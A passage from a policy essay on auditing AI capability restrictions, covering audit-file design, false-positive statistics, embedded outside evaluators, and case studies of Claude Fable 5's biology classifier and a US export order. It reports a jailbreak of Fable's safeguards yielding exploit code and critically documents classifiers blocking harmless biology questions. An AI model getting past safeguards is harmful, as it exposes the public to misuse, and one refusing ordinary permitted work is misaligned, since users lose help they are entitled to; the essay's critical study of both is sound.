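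Automatic expiry could be dangerous if a developer carelessly missed the date and a safeguard against a pandemic switched off. The rule should therefore allow one 30-day extension, with a public explanation, while the developer finishes its tests. When a developer has filtered the training data, expiry would prevent it from applying the same filter to its next model without new evidence, because expiry can't restore the missing knowledge to the existing model.

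## Writing an audit record that outsiders can check

To justify renewing a restriction with fresh evidence, a developer needs a record of the evidence that originally supported it. Some developers already write such records for their safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes documents modelled on the safety cases used in other industries, which link each claim about a system's safety to the evidence and assumptions behind it. In its report on the safeguards for its Claude 4 model, Anthropic explains why it considered the remaining risk low enough. Such documents are meant to show that a safeguard does enough, but an audit record for a capability removal also has to show that the measure doesn't take away too much legitimate capability.

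### What goes in the file

The file below is a proposal, and no law requires it. The developer or agency completes it before the restriction takes effect.

| Entry | Evidence | Who supplies it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A dated statement of the wrongdoer, task, harm and comparison tools | Developer or agency | The statement would fit almost any restriction |
| Strictness | Answers on breadth, people, irreversibility and substitutes | Developer or agency | An answer contradicts another part of the file |
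| Measured effect | Success at the target task with existing tools, the unrestricted model and the restricted one | Outside testers | The model provides no uplift, or the restriction removes less of it than promised |
| Loss profile | Scores in each band, compared with the original model | Developer, using questions written by specialists | The loss in any band exceeds its limit |
| Blocking ratio | Legitimate requests blocked per harmful one, overall and by field | Developer's logs, labelled by outside reviewers | The ratio exceeds its limit overall or in any field |
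| Alternatives rejected | Results of the same tests on each alternative | Developer, with additions from critics | An equally effective measure removes less (strict level) or substantially less (intermediate level) |
| Exemptions | Notices, eligibility rules and decision times | Developer or agency | A required term is missing, or applicants can't find out who qualifies |
| Review date | An expiry date and the evidence needed for renewal | Developer or agency | There is no date, or the evidence will be out of date before then |

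Some entries won't apply to every measure. For instance, a data filter has no blocking ratio because it doesn't block requests. At the lightest level of scrutiny, the developer needs to record only the purpose, the answers on strictness, a plausible account of how the restriction works, and the notices users see.

When a government agency orders the restriction, the agency has to justify it, but the companies have the models and logs. The agency would need to get measurements from the companies and have outsiders check the results, because a company that dislikes the order has a reason to exaggerate what its users lose.

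### Fixing thresholds before the tests

A developer that sets a limit after seeing its results can nearly always choose one it has met. If a filter lowers a model's virology score by 20 points, a limit of 25 will seem reasonable. The developer should therefore write the record in two parts. The first part contains the purpose, the level of scrutiny, the alternatives, the test plan and every numerical limit. The developer gives a dated copy of this part to an outside assessor before any testing, and later adds the results as the second part.

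For a classifier that covers questions about growing dangerous viruses, the first part might require it to remove at least 80% of the model's uplift and block less than 0.1% of legitimate requests in each field. Both numbers are judgements about how much loss is acceptable, not findings from a court or an experiment, and outsiders can dispute them before anyone knows who benefits from them.

The developer may change a limit before testing but must record the reason. After testing, a new limit should apply only to the next round, and the original result stays in the file. In an emergency, the developer can impose a restriction with only the first part complete if the file gives a date for the missing results.

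### How many requests a test needs

Suppose a classifier blocks none of the legitimate requests in a test. Its false-positive rate could still be above zero, because a small test can miss a rare error. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent requests all get through is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

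The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 legitimate requests with no blocks. SecureBio's set of 144 benign biology prompts, described earlier, could show only that the rate is below about 2%, even if none were blocked.

The average rate can be low even when one profession is blocked, so the developer should test each affected field separately. Testing ten fields with 3,000 requests each takes 30,000 requests. Even then, if the true rate in every field were exactly 0.1%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one field would pass by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 5,300 requests per field, or 53,000 in all.

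A test that allows no blocks also often fails good classifiers. A classifier with a true block rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would still block at least one of 3,000 requests about 26% of the time. A classifier at the 0.1% limit would be no more likely to pass a test of 6,300 requests that allows two blocks, but the better classifier would pass it about 97% of the time.

The developer must choose the size of the test in advance and report every run. A classifier at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a developer that ran the test 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one passing result to publish.

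The arithmetic also assumes that the requests are independent. If 3,000 requests come from 150 sessions and the classifier treats every request in a session alike, the test provides only 150 separate pieces of evidence, and the upper bound rises to 2%. Rewording one question many times creates the same problem.

### Invented requests and real ones

The upper bound applies only to requests like those in the test. An employee writing a harmless question about cell cultures will probably produce one tidy sentence. A working virologist might paste in a protocol and several pages of notes, including an abbreviation that the classifier associates with a dangerous pathogen. Testing 30,000 sentences like the employee's gives a precise result only for that kind of request. The Forum warns that internal teams can have blind spots and that results may depend heavily on how closely a test resembles real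 use.

A random sample of real requests is better evidence, but it understates demand if it is taken while the classifier is blocking requests, because people whose questions keep getting blocked stop asking them. A developer can avoid this by first running the new classifier on an existing model's traffic without letting it block anything, and recording what it would have blocked.

Privacy limits this sampling. Users may not want a company to keep their conversations or let reviewers read them. Some organisations have agreements under which the developer keeps none of their data, and these organisations may include the hospitals and security firms whose work a classifier is most likely to block. Software can count blocks without storing any text, but somebody has to read some of the requests to decide which were legitimate.

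The developer could also ask professionals to donate requests from their own work, with identifying details removed. Three hundred virologists giving ten requests each would supply 3,000. Requests from one person are not fully independent, though, and volunteers would probably leave out their most confidential work. In the file, the developer should report results for sampled, donated and invented requests separately, so that a large number of invented ones doesn't obscure a problem in the others.

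### Who checks the file

Outside assessors have recently started working inside two leading AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave workspace and company equipment to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls within them.

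METR had less freedom when three of its staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it redacted nothing.

Redactions can still leave outsiders with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. After a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others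 to verify METR's work".

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms of these assessments vary. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can report which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

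Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

These terms are looser than those in the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which required written approval before publication. But OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, and safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls far short of that.

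Finding out whether a safeguard restricts too much is not a stated aim of any of these assessments. The four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) all concern models that might subvert human control. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, METR's work at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour and monitoring, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. METR also assesses risk at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the consulting firm Accenture will test safeguards, among other work. That testing could be extended to wrongful blocks.

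An assessor who looks only for danger has no reason to object when a classifier blocks most virologists, and might even count it as a strength. The audit therefore needs someone explicitly assigned to look for excessive blocking. SecureBio is a natural candidate because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as an evaluator and it already has benign biology prompts.

Anthropic's update says that evaluators need expertise and independence. The two can conflict here, because penetration testers know best which requests are part of their ordinary work, but a firm that wants the blocked capability for itself would benefit from a finding that the classifier blocks too much. One solution is to have practitioners label which requests are legitimate without telling them which ones the classifier blocked, and to have an assessor with no stake in the result count how many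 legitimate requests it blocked.

### What has to stay secret

Some of the evidence in the file would help attackers, such as any prompts that defeated the classifier, the exact threshold at which it blocks a request, or the dangerous questions in the hazard test. Most evidence about collateral loss carries less risk. An attacker learns little from a virology score that fell by 20 points or from the number of chemists who applied for an exemption. Some harmless test questions should also stay unpublished, because a developer could otherwise adjust its classifier to let those questions through.

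The developer can put the sensitive material in a confidential annex. For each item, the public file would give a number, a one-line description, the reason for secrecy and the names of the outside bodies that have read it. The assessor would say which conclusions depend on the item. Parts of this have precedents. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6 for a March review and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them.

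Before testing, the audit file should name a public body that may read the annex, such as a national AI security institute. Otherwise the developer can decide whether to show the evidence after it knows what the evidence contains. Naming only a committee of the developer's own foundation is not enough, because that committee belongs to the organisation under review.

Commercial secrets need separate treatment. White's letter defends the METR redactions by saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. These may be good reasons to withhold it from the public, but they are weaker reasons to withhold it from an assessor. If a developer says that a narrower filter would have cost too much and then hides the cost, it hasn't met its burden of proof.

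Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. The essay is about the risk that humans lose control of AI, which there is no settled way to measure. Wrongful blocks are much simpler to count, so it may be enough for an assessor to publish the count and the method. A forecast that a model could help cause a pandemic depends more on judgement, so outsiders should see as much of the reasoning as security allows.

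### Three ways to game the record

A developer can redefine its target to match whatever its classifier blocks. Suppose a classifier aimed at weapons work also blocks ordinary questions about cell cultures. If the developer rewrites the target as "virological methods", those questions count as correctly blocked, and the false-positive rate falls without any change to the classifier. Outsiders can check for this by labeling a sample of blocked requests after seeing only the original purpose statement. If the developer labels 95% of the sample harmful and independent virologists label 10% harmful, the developer has probably redefined the target to fit the classifier.

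Easy test questions can make a poor classifier look precise. Any classifier will allow a question about how vaccines work, so a test with thousands of such questions would produce a low upper bound on the share of legitimate requests blocked. An assessor can check for this by running a crude keyword filter on the same test. If the filter does as well as the developer's classifier, the questions are too easy to show that the classifier is precise. It is also a warning sign if the classifier blocks none of the test questions in a field but 2% of the legitimate requests sampled from people who work in it.

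The developer can also choose weak alternatives for comparison. It might spend months tuning a broad data filter, then test a narrow one at a single badly chosen setting. The assessor should look for alternatives that perform far worse than in published work. O'Brien and colleagues' narrower filter, for example, came within half a point of their broad one on hazardous biology. If a developer's own narrow filter removes almost nothing, the assessor should ask how much time and computing went into each option, and let a critic choose the settings for a second test.

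## Two restrictions on Claude Fable 5, put to the tests

Neither Anthropic nor the US government has published a record like this for its 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5. An outsider can still apply the tests to what is public. In the verdicts below, "not knowable" means the evidence needed to decide isn't public. At the two higher levels of scrutiny, that verdict would become "failed" if an assessor asked for the evidence and got none.

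### Blocking biology at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted users. When Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved this fallback, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) later described blocking almost all biology queries at launch as a deliberate choice.

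The company's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. The company said it went further because well-resourced groups might use the model for high-risk research and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

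*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned outside test, put 120 harmless exam questions from MMLU to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked all 15 on school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine, but none on computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

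The write-up stresses that more school biology questions were blocked than virology questions, but a difference of four questions could easily be chance. The result for school biology alone is more convincing. If the 15 questions tested are typical, the true block rate for school biology questions was very probably above 80%. But the tester took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random sample, and Anthropic can change its classifiers at any time.

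The figure of 5% of sessions is compatible with these results, because a small field can be almost entirely blocked without much effect on the average over all users.

Some users got no answer even from the weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, software that called Fable directly received a refusal unless its developer had enabled the fallback. The article says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched to Opus automatically, but the outside tester, who ran Claude Code from a script, got error messages. Claude Code recorded switches in a separate log, so people evaluating Fable had to search it to find out which model had done the work. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* (2026) reports that users complained of sessions stopping in the middle of harmless tasks.

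### The August revision

On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, Anthropic announced a more precise biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable could now help with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

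If that figure holds for real traffic, Anthropic was willing two months later to answer at least 8,500 of every 10,000 biology requests it blocked at launch. How bad that is depends on how many of the 8,500 were harmful. If none were, blocking them had no benefit. Suppose instead that one was, so the launch classifier blocked 8,499 harmless requests to stop it. At $1 per wrongful block, the earlier figure for a user who gets most of the value from the weaker model, stopping that request would need to avert about $8,500 of expected harm. That is a low threshold if the danger is an outbreak. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't say how often the classifier misses such research.

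Anthropic has also applied the 85% reduction to two different groups of requests. In its August post, it applied the figure to all biology fallbacks. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it applied the figure to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If such requests made up 60% of the launch fallbacks, cutting them by 85% would reduce the total by only 51%.

Fable 5.1 kept the block on life-science research. Researchers can now apply for Mythos, but Fable's safeguards still intervene in version 5.2, released in November. Anthropic publishes one measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap the company attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap is small, but the test covers many sciences, so it is weak evidence of how much the safeguards affect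 a virologist's work.

### The biology block, test by test

The first step is to choose the level of scrutiny. The launch block covered a whole subject and affected the general public, but Anthropic could loosen it without retraining Fable. The level therefore depends on whether users had a substitute. A student could get a similar answer from Opus 4.8, so the block on schoolwork gets intermediate scrutiny.

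The answer is different for researchers. Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is true, researchers who need the same capabilities have no good alternative to Fable. The block on research therefore falls under the strict test, both at launch and after August, because it still covers whole subjects and most of a profession.

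| Test | At launch | Since August | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose | Failed | Not knowable | Anthropic only |
| Danger reduced | Not knowable | Not knowable | Anthropic only |
| Knowledge kept in the model | Passed | Passed | Anthropic only |
| Legitimate requests blocked | Failed for school biology, otherwise not knowable | Not knowable | An outside test at launch, Anthropic since |
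| Less restrictive alternatives | Not knowable | Not knowable | Anthropic only |
| Benefit outweighs loss | Not knowable | Not knowable | Anthropic only |
| Notice | Passed in Anthropic's apps | Passed in Anthropic's apps | Anthropic and outside evaluators |
| Exemptions, appeal and expiry | Failed | Failed | Anthropic only |

**Purpose.** Anthropic named the people it feared and the harm, a biological weapon, but no task more specific than dangerous biological research. Almost any restriction on biology would serve a purpose that broad. The new classifier's rules presumably define the tasks, but the August post gives only broad examples.

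**Danger.** The test on viral shells compares the model with existing tools, as a purpose statement requires. But it measures a step in gene therapy, and Anthropic calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict. Later evidence is closer to the feared harm. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that the company disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. These cases are some evidence of the "actual problem" required in *Brown*, and they fit a worry about experts better than one about novices. They don't show how much more help Fable would have given those scientists than Opus would have.

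The block removes that difference in capability, which may be shrinking. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 82.6%. Mythos 5.1, whose biology capabilities Anthropic was restricting in September, scored 79.1%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%. If the weaker model is nearly as capable, sending a request to it protects the public only as far as its own safeguards do, so an assessor would need its scores with those safeguards on.

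**Blocked requests.** Answering a question about giraffes wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic could reply that a classifier with a wide margin is harder to trick, because a disguised request has to look very safe to get through. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a question about growing cells, but much less so for a school exam. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many harmful virology requests the classifier stops, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio for virology.

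**Alternatives.** Anthropic's main defence is that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable's release by "weeks or months". Delay would have been more restrictive, because everyone would have gone without the model for every purpose. Biologists still had Opus 4.8, so they lost nothing compared with the day before the launch, but by that standard no restriction imposed at release would count as a loss, however broad it was. The better comparison is with Mythos 5.

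Anthropic also had alternatives besides delay. It could have tried a classifier that allowed textbook biology, or opened verified access for biologists on the first day. The company's apology for its hidden limits on AI development, quoted by Willison (2026), suggests why the first option may have been hard. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower. Anthropic may therefore have accepted a broader biology block in order to keep it visible. It published no test of a narrower classifier from June, so outsiders can't tell whether one would have withstood attacks.

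**Expiry.** The launch block lasted 59 days, and the company spent at least part of that time building a replacement for it, which is how a temporary restriction should work. The block on professional research has no end date and has now lasted almost six months, through two new versions of the model.

### The order of 12 June

The US Commerce Department imposed the second restriction three days after the launch, in a confidential letter to Anthropic. The letter barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

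The government gave no public explanation at the time. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and had written code showing how to exploit one of them. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, described the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

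Anthropic's own statements can support a reasonable case for the order. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with a set of safeguards, and somebody had got past some of them within days. External testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test before launch. An official who learns of one gap can't immediately know how many others there are, so pausing access for a fortnight to find out could be sensible.

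Anthropic's later testing undercuts that case. The company found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and neither the government nor Amazon has published its own comparison.

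### The order, test by test

The order removed everything the two models could do, from nearly everyone who used them. Because it was reversible and other models could replace Fable for many tasks, it would get intermediate scrutiny, except for users whose work needed the most capable model, where scrutiny would be strict. The verdicts below are the same at either level.

| Test | Verdict | Source of the evidence |
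|---|---|---|
| Clear purpose | Failed | The letter, as legal commentators describe it |
| Danger reduced | Not knowable | Anthropic only |
| Similar dangers left alone | Failed if Anthropic's tests are right | Anthropic only |
| Legitimate use lost | Failed | Anthropic, press reports and a company that sued |
| Less restrictive alternatives | Not knowable | Anthropic only |
| Benefit outweighs loss | Not knowable | Anthropic only |
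| Notice and exemptions | Failed | The letter and Anthropic |

**Purpose.** Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The letter didn't explain which of these uses the models made possible, and it barred all foreign nationals, not just those from the listed countries. Its stated legal ground and the reported jailbreak don't obviously concern the same danger.

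**Danger.** By Anthropic's figures, the Amazon report showed no uplift, because tools already available did equally well. Under the formula proposed earlier, a restriction aimed only at those results fails. But the tests covered only the vulnerabilities in that report, and an attacker might have reached others by the same route. Officials may also have had intelligence they couldn't publish. The inference accepted in *TikTok*, however, rested on substantial evidence, and the public can't see whether there was any here.

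**Similar dangers.** If GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, the government should have explained why it didn't restrict that model too. The government couldn't have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and foreign users could switch to it.

**Legitimate use.** The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic also shut out Americans, but the reasoning in *Pappert* makes the government responsible for that. The judge there blamed the state, not the internet providers, for the crude blocking, and a company told to exclude foreigners immediately, with no means of identifying them, has even less choice than the providers had. The excess is clear without a count of blocked requests, because the order used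 a rule about hostile militaries to cut off an ally's safety testers.

**Alternatives.** The government could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the fault, limited the order to the countries in the rule it cited, or told Anthropic to send all security-related requests to Opus 4.8, much as it was already doing with biology. Under *McCullen*, officials would have to show that they had seriously considered such measures. They may have considered them in private. Any of these measures might also have left the fault exposed for longer than a shutdown would.

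The order came without notice, and affected users had no public statement of reasons to contest. The 26 June approval for certain US organisations was a kind of exemption, but it came two weeks late and covered only Mythos.

### The classifier that replaced the order

While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the reported behaviour. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Showing a miss rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts without a miss, and Anthropic doesn't say how many it made. The closest thing to a government view on the safeguards is Anthropic's report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were extremely strong.

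The new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gave no figure. The classifier was plainly better than the order, because users lost some requests instead of access to the whole model.

The classifier does much worse as a restriction in its own right. Anthropic maintains that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could do. If so, blocking that work removes no uplift. Blocked requests also go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless the safeguards on Opus stop the request, an attacker loses almost nothing, while a programmer whose debugging gets flagged loses Fable's help. The best defence of the classifier is that it keeps attackers further from the model's dangerous abilities and that it got everyone's access back.

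Anthropic lifted part of the restriction in September by letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits. It told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards, and in the same announcement described the change as 60% fewer false positives. Part of the drop came from allowing work the company had previously meant to block, which helps defenders but doesn't make the classifier more accurate.

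The definition of a false positive also varies. In the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't intended to block, and says it chose a wider safety margin because the model was more capable. Blocks within that margin are intentional, so they don't count as false positives under this definition, even when the request is harmless. The August post on biology counts them. An assessor should use the August definition for both subjects, because the user loses the same thing either way. Anthropic also reports in the card that Fable 5.1's safeguards trigger more often than Opus 5's.

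On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of ordinary coding work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so most of the 5.1-point gap probably comes from tasks that Fable's remaining blocks redirected to a weaker model.

### What the legal dispute was about

Failing these borrowed tests doesn't make the order unlawful. The legal dispute was mostly about whether the Commerce Department had the power to issue it. An agency with clear authority can still use it too broadly, and even a narrowly tailored order is void if no statute permits it.

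The letter used the department's power to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. To cover people inside the United States, the department relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's essay doubts that using Fable fits this definition. A user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it.

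The department would most likely reply that access to the model resembles a transfer of technology if a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers. According to the essay, the rules on deemed exports are an awkward precedent for that argument because they exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although an expert can laboriously work back from it to the source code. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised another theory, that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter targeted the models and named no such items.

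Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and it told the court that losing the models had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026), the company argued that the order went beyond the statutes on export controls and emergency economic powers. The suit touched on free expression only in arguing that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the emergency powers.

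Anthropic was not a party to the case. Its separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, involved different powers. A federal appeals court ruled against the company in that dispute on 25 September (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court did not rule on that question or on whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export.

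## Where the legal analogy fits and where it fails

The most obvious difficulty with judging a developer by tests that courts wrote for governments is that a model's users have no constitutional claim against Anthropic. They might have one against the government, but Legion dropped its suit before any court could decide what rights they have.

### Who the tests bind

The First Amendment restrains only the government, and a company may have a constitutional right to refuse a virologist's question. At a September panel published by NetCaucus (2026), Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, repeated his view that a developer's design choices are protected expression, including how firmly a model pushes back. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC said that much of what developers do to build a chatbot isn't expressive.

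Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises an August ruling in which a federal court in San Jose protected platforms' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it. The ruling may help developers because, if other courts applied that distinction to AI, a model's refusals could have more protection than its answers.

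Critics could therefore object that applying narrow tailoring to developers imposes the test on the kind of party it normally protects. A newspaper, for example, does not have to prove that it had no less restrictive option before it rejects an article. But a developer that says it restricts a model to prevent an epidemic is making a factual claim about a danger, which newspapers rarely do when they reject articles. Outsiders can check whether the restriction fits that danger without disputing the developer's right to refuse. This reply supports a voluntary standard, but a law requiring every developer to meet that standard would be harder to defend, because developers could challenge the law as a burden on their own speech.

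Constitutional limits do apply when the government acts against a developer. The Pentagon applied a supply-chain label to Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the label was probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. It also found that Anthropic had no notice or chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had ignored a duty to consider less intrusive measures. An appeals court later ruled against the company in the wider dispute. The retaliation finding concerned what Anthropic told the press, which is a separate matter from whether a limit built into Claude is speech.

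When officials pressure a company, it can be hard to tell whether a decision is the government's or the company's own. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that officials can't coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A "voluntary" capability removal that follows a regulator's threat could therefore face constitutional review. The developer should record any official request in the audit file so outsiders can tell who made the decision.

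### Weights, code and answers

A government order has to pass free speech tests only if it restricts speech, and courts haven't settled which parts of an AI system count as speech. The main early case, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), concerned ordinary software. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a government licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal appeals court protected the program's source code because programmers use such code to exchange ideas, but it did not extend that protection to object code, which is written for machines. Mark and Scher note that the decision isn't binding precedent, and that later courts have looked at how much of a program is expressive and how much is functional.

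Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights. Engineers write, read and debate the algorithms, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They compare a model to a skyscraper. The building's plans communicate ideas among architects and engineers, but its lift shafts and fire exits get no First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher acknowledge the possible reply that a model's function is to produce expression, which makes its functional and expressive parts harder to separate than a building's.

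If courts accept the view that a model's weights aren't speech, the measures that take the most from users could get the least scrutiny. An order to delete knowledge of virology from the weights might escape First Amendment review, while an order to block some of the model's answers about virology would not, even though the deletion removes more and is harder to reverse. A court could still apply the First Amendment to the deletion order, because a government can restrict speech by targeting the materials needed to produce it. Barthold's example on the panel was a tax on a newspaper's ink and paper, which violates the First Amendment although ink isn't speech.

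Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's answers as the speech of people using a tool, without giving the model speech rights of its own. Under their analysis, even instructions for a biological weapon would count as speech, so a law requiring developers to filter such text might face strict scrutiny. They think a precise enough law could survive it.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued the company after the death of her teenage child, who had used its chatbots. The company claimed First Amendment protection for the chatbots' output, comparing it to the dialogue of video game characters. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that basis, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output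 was speech. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

The free-speech organisation FIRE had urged an appeal, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection for AI output, the government would have almost limitless power over what these systems may tell people. The issue has come up again in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of one victim disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence.

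### A law against one capability

A 2026 Minnesota law comes close to ordering the removal of a single capability. According to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), the law bars developers and website operators from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued to block the law.

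The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law regulates conduct because it only restricts which features a tool may have. If courts accept that argument, a government could describe almost any capability removal as a rule about features, for example by calling a ban on answering virology questions a ban on a "virology feature".

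The two sides also disagree about overbreadth. xAI says the law would stop a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman. The state answers that anyone may still make the picture with Photoshop, and that obvious satire isn't realistic enough for the law to cover. The state adds that xAI reported figures for abuse, including 50,000 suspended accounts in 2026, but none for the lawful images xAI says the ban would prevent. The company presumably has the records to estimate both.

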